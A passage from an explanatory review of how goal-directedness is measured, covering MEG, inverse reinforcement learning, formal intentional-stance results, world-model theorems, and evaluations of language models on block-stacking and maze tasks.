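The score also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by a negative number, which turns a desire for cheese into an aversion to it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as one that always gets it. This is because MEG measures how far behaviour is from accidental, and missing the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative score to every policy that does worse than chance.

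The score is never negative, and a system that chooses completely at random scores zero. The highest score is the sum of $\log|\text{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, and a system reaches it if its policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst. A mouse that chooses once between two directions can score at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that makes ten choices among four directions can score up to $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$. A larger problem gives a system more opportunity to show that it has a goal, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

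A thermostat can get the maximum score of 0.69 per reading for the goal of keeping a room at 20°, just as the perfect mouse does for cheese. It does so if one of its two settings always brings the room closer to 20° and it always picks that setting. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case because a mechanical rule predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal does. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so a high score doesn't rule out an equally good mechanical explanation.

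MEG gives a score of 0 when nothing the system does can affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this with the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so they argue that any agent counts as directed towards whatever it can't influence. They acknowledge that MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there. This reply treats 0 as a sign of full goal-directedness, but on MEG's scale it means there is no evidence of a goal. They are right, however, that the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't care.

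In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility, so the score for ending up in the black hole is 0. They suggest that the result may depend on what it means to "affect" the utility, but the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility.

### Means that look like ends

An investigator may not know which goal to test. For example, she may suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore choose a set of target variables, consider every utility function over them, and take the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions to consider, which correspond to the mouse wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it,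 and being indifferent.

Their theorem on what they call pseudo-terminal goals concerns things that a system might want only as means. Suppose that a system's decisions $D$ tell us nothing more about a target $T$ once we know some variables $S$ that come in between. Then

$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \leq \text{MEG}_S(D).$$

The system therefore looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. The proof gives each state $s$ the utility that the system can expect to follow from it:

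$$U^S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U^T(t).$$

Every policy has the same expected utility under $U^S$ as under $U^T$, so any prediction based on the end can also be made from the means.

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice can't see the cheese, which is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through the square it ends up in. If it always chooses right, its goal-directedness score is 0.69 both for getting the cheese and for being in the right-hand square. An observer who knows only these scores can't tell whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand side. Kenton and colleagues' test for telling ends from means can distinguish the two.

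The condition on $S$ matters. Suppose the cheese is on each side equally often, and the mouse isn't on ice, can see the cheese, and always goes to it. The mouse still scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but 0 for position alone, since it goes left and right equally often. Position isn't enough here because the mouse's decision carries extra information about where the cheese was.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a system pursuing a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so investigators don't have to follow the consequences of its actions indefinitely. But they do have to measure enough about tomorrow to capture every way today's decisions could affect next week.

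### CliffWorld

For a system that makes many decisions in sequence, calculating the score means finding the right $\beta$ for a policy that looks ahead. The formula is the same as before, except that the expected utility of an option now includes what the system can expect from its own imperfect choices later on. The slope of the predictive accuracy as $\beta$ changes is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

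where $\pi_\beta$ is the model policy. If the real system earns more than the model, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and if it earns less, the algorithm lowers it. For a known utility function, the accuracy has a single peak, so this procedure finds or approaches the right answer. If the utility function is unknown and a neural network represents the possibilities, the algorithm adjusts the network as well. It may then settle on a peak that isn't the highest, so the result is only a lower bound.

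MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the player one extra square upwards. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a cliff square, and loses 1 for any other square. The "known" score uses these rewards. The "unknown" score comes from a neural network that can assign any value to each square, and is an average over several runs.

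In the first experiment, the player acted at random some of the time and followed the best policy otherwise.

| Setting for random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As expected, both scores fell towards zero as the player became more random. In the second experiment, the player always followed the best policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

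| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known score fell as the task became easier, although it rose slightly between three goal squares and four. They explain that doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. A player that performs an easy task perfectly can therefore score lower than one that does the same on a hard task. The unknown score stayed high because the player kept heading for the nearest goal squares even when there were four. The neural network could therefore fit a narrower and more demanding goal than the real one to the player's moves.

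Across the two tables, a perfect player scored at least 16.8 for the known goal but, surprisingly, a player with the smallest amount of randomness scored only 2.4. This is probably because MEG's model player makes minor mistakes much more often than serious ones, whereas a player that moves at random steps off the cliff as readily as it wastes a move. No single value of $\beta$ fits such a player well. The score for the known goal can therefore fall sharply when a system's mistakes don't follow the model player's pattern, even if the system pursues the goal most of the time.

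With one goal square, the search presumably missed the best utility function in at least some runs. The unknown score is the highest score over all possible utility functions, so it should never be lower than the known score if the network can represent the true rewards. But the unknown score averaged 34.3, and the known score averaged 37.8. The grid had forty squares, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for much larger problems.

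### One mouse, several scores

The mouse with the faulty joint, which always commands a move towards the cheese but actually moves towards it only 90% of the time, shows how the score depends on the boundary. If the joint is part of the environment, the mouse's decisions are its commands. It always gives the best one, so it scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the joint is part of the mouse, its decisions are its movements, and the score is

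$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.33 + 0.69 \approx 0.37.$$

The score is also 0.37 if the joint is outside the mouse, its failures are fixed in advance, and the model treats them as something the mouse could have known. The command "towards" is then best only 90% of the time.

Moving the boundary can change which of two systems scores as more goal-directed. Suppose a second mouse has a sound joint but turns away from the cheese 5% of the time. It scores 0.49 wherever we draw the boundary, because its movements always match its commands. The first mouse scores higher than that (0.69) with joints outside the boundary, but lower (0.37) with joints inside. Ranking systems by goal-directedness therefore requires settling the boundary first.

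The choice of target variables has an even greater effect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions and the utility functions are flexible enough, because some utility function makes whatever the system does optimal. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. To avoid this problem, they propose choosing targets that exclude the actions, such as the state of the world afterwards. One could also penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do.

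The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the system cares about. A mouse that goes left or right to find water may score zero when tested only for cheese, even though it pursues water consistently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating the score as evidence relative to the chosen set of variables, and not treating a low score as proof that the system has no goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such measures have the advantage of making the interpretation explicit, because they name the candidate goals. Critics can then see which goals an investigator tested and propose others, but the measure doesn't determine which ones she should include.

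The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Suppose a mouse always heads for the cheese by day but moves at random at night, even though it can smell where the cheese is. If half our observations are from the daytime, the mouse moves towards the cheese 75% of the time overall and scores 0.13. If 90% are from the daytime, it scores 0.49. In a task with several steps, the system's choices partly determine which situations arise. Two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

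This is also why Kenton and colleagues' objection about accidents applies to MEG. Suppose an investigator treats the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision among ten possible sizes, only one of which stops the water. The rock has that size, so it gets the maximum score of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for stopping water. If she varies the width of the pipe evenly over ten values and includes it among the things the rock could respond to, the rock fits only one time in ten. That is no better than chance, so its score drops to zero. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues propose calculating MEG from behaviour under interventions, which might separate real goals from spurious ones. They leave this to future work and say the primary drawback of their measure is that it doesn't yet do this.

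### Measures since 2024

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* does test predictions under interventions, though for groups. It evaluates how accurately a model of the group as a single agent predicts what happens when somebody changes the members' preferences.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) defines "goal sensitivity" for systems that take a goal as an input. It is how much better a system achieves a goal when it aims for that goal than when it aims for a different one. A system that does the same thing whatever goal we give it has a sensitivity of zero, even if it achieves one of those goals perfectly. The measure therefore excludes accidental success, but it can't be applied to a wild mouse, because we can't simply give the mouse a new goal. A low value may also be due to the environment, since each environment allows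 only a certain amount of control.

Another approach is to measure how far a system's actions are from the best ones, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does in grid mazes. But a system may fall short because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring the system's capabilities, then comparing its performance with what it could have achieved by using them fully. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random is negative, so a system that always fails no longer scores the same as one that always succeeds. A score above 1 would mean that the investigators had misjudged the system's capabilities.

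By this standard, the mouse with the faulty joint scores 1 if we count the joint as a limit on its capabilities, because it gets the cheese 90% of the time and no mouse with that joint could do better. A mouse with a sound joint that gets the cheese 90% of the time because it is easily distracted scores only 0.8, since chance would give it 50% and full effort 100%. The investigator has to test the joint separately to know which mouse she has. She also has to decide that distractibility isn't itself a limit on the mouse's capabilities.

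## Is the goal in the system or in the observer's description of it?

An investigator who may propose any goal she likes will always find several that fit. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the right and nothing on the left, and turns right every time. If it is doing as well as it can, its behaviour tells her only that

$$R(\text{right}) \geq R(\text{left}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for each turn. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 5 and −2. So do 0 and 0, because a mouse that gets the same reward either way can't do better than turn right. Ng and Russell made this point in 2000, when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a system's reward function from its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever a system does.

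She could exclude zero by considering only goals for which turning right is strictly better. But she has also assumed that the mouse chooses well. If she drops that assumption, very different goals predict the same turn:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| To get the cheese | Takes the best option | Turns right |
| To avoid the cheese | Takes the worst option | Turns right |
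| Nothing | Turns right whatever the rewards | Turns right |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Call a system's way of choosing its planner, $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, gives the same policy and takes only a few more symbols to describe. The third row is barely longer than the first, because the trick that turns Orseau and colleagues' agents into devices works here too: a planner $p_\pi$ can do whatever $p$ does with $R$ and ignore the rewards it is given. If $K$ is the length of the shortest description, then

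$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every system, however complicated.

This matters more for people than for mice, because people's mistakes are complicated. A smoker who lights a cigarette after resolving to quit may want the cigarette more than she wants to quit, or she may be failing to do what she wants. The second explanation may be less simple, because it has to describe both a goal and a weakness. An observer who accepts it anyway is relying on something besides simplicity, such as knowledge of how addiction works.

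### Choosing the environment

An observer can learn more by choosing which decisions the system faces. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity is unavoidable because some changes to the rewards, such as doubling them all, never change which policy is best. "Experimental" ambiguity arises because the observer has not seen the system in the right environments. Amin and Singh show that a good choice of environments removes this second kind, and that in one of their settings a small number is enough.

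A mouse with two levers shows why. The left lever always gives water. The right lever gives cheese with probability $p$, which the experimenter sets, and otherwise gives nothing. If nothing is worth 0, the mouse should prefer the right lever whenever

$$p \cdot R(\text{cheese}) > R(\text{water}).$$

A mouse that switches levers at $p = 0.6$ values water at 0.6 times as much as cheese. The experimenter can find the switching point to within 0.001 in ten settings by starting at $p = 0.5$ and halving the remaining range each time. Watching the mouse turn right at a fork a thousand times would not reveal this number. Yet according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work used data from one fixed environment. The work that used several environments aimed to imitate behaviour in them, not to predict it in new ones.

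The calculation needs strong assumptions. The mouse must want the same things in every environment, know how each lever is set, and choose the best lever. The experimenter must be able to set $p$ as she likes. If the mouse might choose badly, its goals again can't be told apart from its mistakes. A mouse that dislikes both cheese and water, and always takes the option it likes least, switches at the same setting. Zero reward is still consistent with the behavior too, because a mouse with nothing to gain might happen to switch there. Kenton and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that an indifferent agent always breaks ties in the same way.

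The mouse's beliefs cause a further difficulty. If the mouse thinks the right lever pays out 50% of the time when the true figure is 60%, then a switch at 60% means it values water half as much as cheese. The switching point that the observer sees depends on both the mouse's beliefs and its values. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour alone, even in principle.

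### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the investigator knows exactly how a machine's internal state changes. They ask when the investigator can consistently interpret the machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process whose state the decision maker can't see directly. Under this interpretation, the machine's internal states are beliefs about the hidden state, and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. Their criterion for taking the intentional stance is consistency with the machine's dynamics, rather than Dennett's criterion of improved prediction.

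Let $m$ be the machine's internal state, $\omega(m)$ its output in that state, and $m'$ the state it enters after receiving input $i$. The investigator then supplies an imagined world:

- a set of hidden states $h$;
- a probability $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$ that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and sends input $i$ when the machine does $a$;
- a reward for each action in each hidden state;
- a map $\psi(h \mid m)$, which gives the probability that a machine in state $m$ supposedly assigns to $h$.

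For a machine that doesn't behave randomly, and for inputs that these beliefs allow, the map is consistent if

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}.$$

The right-hand side is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after input $i$, so the machine's new state must represent that belief. To count as pursuing a goal, the machine must also satisfy $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes expected reward.

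A toy mouse with one bit of memory can meet both conditions. At each step a lamp lights up on the left or the right. The toy remembers which side it was and rolls that way. In one interpretation, the toy wants cheese, the cheese jumps to a random side at each step, and the lamp lights up on the cheese's side 90% of the time. After a flash on the left, the toy should believe that the cheese is there with probability

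$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

Earlier flashes don't matter because the cheese has moved since, so one bit of memory is enough. Rolling left is then the best action.

The toy's dynamics exclude some other interpretations. If the investigator instead says that the cheese never moves, a second flash on the left should raise the toy's confidence from 0.9 to about 0.99, but its memory is the same after two flashes as after one. The only consistent beliefs would be complete certainty about one side, and a toy that wanted cheese and was certain where the cheese was would never roll the other way.

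But many interpretations remain. The lamp could be right 70% of the time instead of 90%. Or the toy could want to avoid the cheese and believe that the lamp usually lights up on the wrong side. The investigator can also imagine a world whose hidden state is a copy of the toy's own memory, and say that the toy wants to roll to whichever side is recorded there. This last method works for any machine that doesn't behave randomly, so having a consistent interpretation doesn't distinguish agents from other machines.

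Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine together with its interpretation an agent, which places the goal partly in the description. The machine never receives the rewards, and neither the rewards nor the hidden states need to exist physically. The beliefs need not be true either. The interpretation in which the toy wants cheese stays consistent in a room that has never contained cheese. Unlike the test of Kenton and colleagues, their test does not depend on how the machine came about. Biehl and Virgo adopt these commitments to make a precise definition possible and don't claim that real organisms meet them. The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so a brain that only approximates it would not meet the definition.

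### A goal for every deterministic system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) ignores a system's internal state and considers only how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. It pairs the system with an imagined environment that includes a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The system counts as rational if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment then represents both the system's beliefs and its goal.

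Every system is rational in at least one such environment, though the environment may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a goal and a set of beliefs specify behaviour completely, so that only one policy is optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that this is possible if and only if the policy is deterministic. If a random policy is optimal, so is each deterministic policy that it mixes, so it can't be the only optimal one. For a deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible forever. For example, a thermostat that heats only below 20° follows the only optimal policy in a world where failing to heat below 20°, or heating at any other time, makes success impossible.

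McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that agents behave in some special way that an observer could test for. They cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that must overcome this problem. That method allows only a few goals and not every imaginable environment, so the theorem doesn't show that it fails. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet explain why one attribution is better or more natural than another, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation.

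A goal can specify random behaviour if the alternatives are limited enough. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver problem from game theory. In that problem, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. She leaves too early if she always exits, and misses both if she never does. If she continues past each exit with probability $c$, she succeeds with probability $c(1-c)$, which peaks at 25% when $c = 1/2$. This random policy is therefore uniquely best for a driver without memory.

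Their work also shows that an observer can't always attribute beliefs and goals separately. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, action A would bring a second success, but if it fails, only action B can bring a first one. The system can't tell which has happened, but its action matters only if it has failed, so it should choose B. An observer who assumes the system is pursuing future success would conclude that it believes it has failed, although the chance of failure was only 10%. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", because the attributed beliefs change as though success had not occurred. They show that the observer can always restore ordinary Bayesian updating by describing the environment differently, so that success can happen only once.

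### What competence reveals

These results give the observer a lot of freedom because the beliefs she attributes don't have to match the real world. She has less freedom when the system behaves successfully. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate world model, which here means an estimate of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of its environment, a Markov decision process.

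The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The system sees the state, doesn't randomise, and takes a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the system's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The estimate $\hat P$ that one can extract from its policy then satisfies

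$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice has a 0.75 probability of sliding to the side it chose. If a system in its place could follow instructions perfectly up to depth 101, an investigator could recover this probability to within about 0.06. If the system were only half as successful as possible, the error could be up to 0.09. Greater depth compensates for frequent failure, so even a system that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough sequences.

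To extract the probability, the investigator in effect asks the system to place bets. The system will try to go right 20 times, and its first action shows whether it is betting on at most $r$ successes or on more than $r$. With a success probability of 0.75, "more than 14" wins 62% of the time, but "more than 15" wins only 41%. A perfect system therefore switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 15, and the investigator estimates the probability as $15/20 = 0.75$. This reverses the two-lever experiment, where the experimenter knew the probabilities and inferred what the mouse wanted, since the investigator now knows what the system is trying to do and infers the probabilities.

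| Known | Inferred | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World model | The theorem of Richens and colleagues |

The theorem doesn't apply to systems that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy optimal only for goals about the next state sets no useful limit on any transition probability. To land on the right-hand square in one step, the mouse needs to know which choice is more likely to take it there, but not how likely.

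They also tested the method on systems that break its assumptions. They trained these systems on records of random behaviour that varied in length, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the systems failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the systems could handle. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, though 20 states is very few.

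*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that randomise and to environments they can't fully see. For randomising systems in fully visible environments, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Some such limit is needed because a system could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin. Exactly one bet wins, so the system would win half the time, whatever the true probability is. That is always at least half the best possible chance, and it requires no knowledge of the environment.

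An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns systems that adapt to changes in their environment instead of pursuing new goals. In Levine's illustration, a system chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of this condition and records when the system switches treatments. Because she knows the system's goal is to cure the patient, she can calculate how effective it takes each treatment to be. If a system responds nearly perfectly to enough such changes, its responses determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. Passing Kenton and colleagues' test over a wide range of interventions would therefore require a good deal of causal information.

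Richens and colleagues note that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. For example, suppose a room's lamp and radio always turn on together. A system can plan around them without knowing which one activates the other, but it needs to know this if somebody may disconnect one.

None of this shows that the system consults a model or has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses one to plan. An enormous list pairing every instruction and history with the right action would also satisfy the theorem. The investigator also supplies the goal, so the theorem doesn't show what the system would pursue without instructions.

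### A convenience, a pattern or an internal state

The zero reward, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planners and McGregor and colleagues' theorem all show that an observer can always attribute more than one goal to the same behaviour. Someone who regards goals as merely a convenient way of predicting behaviour can cite these results, but they don't show that all the descriptions are equally good. If the mouse wants the cheese, we can predict that it will turn left when the cheese moves to the left and the mouse knows. We can't predict anything about an unobserved situation from "the mouse wants to do exactly what it does", because that description can only be fitted to behaviour afterwards.

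The experiments that vary the environment favour the view that a goal is a real pattern in behaviour. Any two experimenters who test the mouse with the levers will find that it switches at 0.6, whatever they think about its mind, and the result helps them predict its choices when the levers are rearranged. They need an assumption about how the mouse chooses before they can say that it likes cheese and chooses well, rather than that it hates cheese and chooses badly. That assumption affects what they call the pattern, but not whether it exists. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, also leaves open whether the mouse likes or hates cheese, because it gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

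The evidence that goals are internal states is weaker. Biehl and Virgo connect internal states to beliefs, but no part of their machine has to store the reward. In the toy mouse, only the connection between its memory and its wheels corresponds to a goal. By contrast, the position of a thermostat's dial is an internal state that sets its goal, because turning the dial from 20° to 18° changes the temperature the thermostat maintains and leaves the rest of its mechanism alone. Yet the dial hardly makes the thermostat more of an agent, and a thermostat whose manufacturer fixed the target at 20° behaves exactly like one whose dial is set to 20°. To tell them apart, an investigator has to open the case, find a part that sets the target, and check that changing it changes the temperature the thermostat maintains.

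## How goal-directed are language models by these measures?

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models, which are neural networks that continue a piece of text. A model can act if another program carries out the commands in its text and sends back the results. The model usually receives its goal in a prompt, the text that starts the exchange, so researchers don't have to guess which goal to test.

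### Ability and effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests models on tasks with simulated toy blocks. In one task, Information Gathering, the model has three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, but the model can learn their heights only by measuring them, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model may take any number of readings. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm.

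A model that builds a low tower may be bad at estimating heights, or it may not have bothered to measure enough. To separate these, the researchers also give each model the sole job of estimating one block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]},$$

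where $R$ is the height of the model's tower, $R_0$ the height of two blocks picked at random, and $R_c$ the height that the simulated builder reaches.

Suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of four have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest total 17 cm. Two models both build towers that average 16.2 cm. One measures poorly even when it has nothing else to do, and its simulated builder also reaches 16.2 cm, so it scores 1. The other measures well, and its simulated builder reaches 16.6 cm. It scores $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$ because it left some of its ability unused.

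The other three main tasks need more abilities, each of which the researchers test separately:

- **Cognitive Effort:** the model knows the heights and must say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** it must also build the towers, while 20% of its commands turn into random ones and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
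- **Combined:** it must do all this after measuring the blocks itself.

In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 random set-ups for each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Both still seemed to fall short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then continued without taking any more.

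The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they carried out plans as well within the full task as when that was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at carrying out a plan by itself but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

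### Laziness or a different goal?

To test whether models take fewer measurements in larger tasks because long conversations make them worse at everything, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall, at least for these models.

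Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better at Information Gathering when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Since encouragement doesn't teach a model to measure, this suggests that some of the shortfall came from a lack of effort. But even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its measured ability would have allowed.

It is harder to rule out that the models were pursuing another goal quite well. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly. The score measures directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, so it counts the height of the tower and doesn't penalise extra readings. If it deducted 0.1 cm of height for each reading, stopping early could be the best policy, and the same behaviour could score close to 1. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that is weakly goal-directed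 from one that is balancing height against the number of readings.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks falls down and the model can either rebuild it or give up. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That is plausible, but all the evidence comes from one world of blocks, and they say that establishing it would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. They also left out runs that the models didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Some of those runs might have been the best examples of a model losing track of its goal.

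### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* focuses on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers ran it ten times in each of 300 mazes, which varied in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to dense walls. The model sees the whole maze as text, with the goal marked G, and chooses one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route in the smallest mazes, compared with 78.7% in the largest. The average share fell from 100% in mazes with no inner walls to 66.6% in those with the densest walls.

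The researchers then changed features that shouldn't matter to a system trying to reach G. They rotated, reflected and transposed each maze, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as favouring moves to the right.

This test is weaker than the one Kenton and colleagues propose, which checks whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Rotating the maze moves G, but the model can see its new position, and the command UP still moves the model up. A closer equivalent would be to make UP move the model down and see whether it learns to use DOWN to go up.

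Keys affected the model more than rotations did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached G in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still reached G 98.9% of the time. However, it picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time, while a model with no preference would do so about half the time. It succeeded in 71.4% of attempts with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

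The researchers suggest that the model learned during training that keys are worth having, because collecting them so often leads to progress in games. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which has a section on how keys work and includes the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". The model may have been following an instruction that no longer applied. If reaching G is the only candidate goal, the detours are mistakes. An investigator who also considered collecting keys as a goal could predict some of them.

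### Reading a map from the model

The model may take a wrong turn while heading for G because it represents G in the wrong place. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what is in each square of the maze from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but was worse at finding walls.

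The researchers worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

But the probe also makes mistakes, and moves that look wrong on the decoded map are often right in the real maze. The last two rows of this table combine the researchers' reported error rates.

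| Share of all moves | 7 × 7 mazes | 15 × 15 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the real maze | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Best on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Best only on the decoded map | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Best only in the real maze | 8.6% | 13.1% |

If the decoded map accurately captured the model's beliefs, and the model acted on them, the map should account for more of the model's moves than the real maze does. It accounts for about as many in the largest mazes and fewer in the smallest. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one square for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. This is weak evidence, though, because extra candidates make more moves count as "best" whatever the model does.

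The activations also carry some information about what the model will do next. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about a maze, another small network predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% by guessing. The activations from before the reasoning were more useful for predicting longer sequences. Predictions from them got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often contain straight stretches, so repeating one direction should also beat random guessing.

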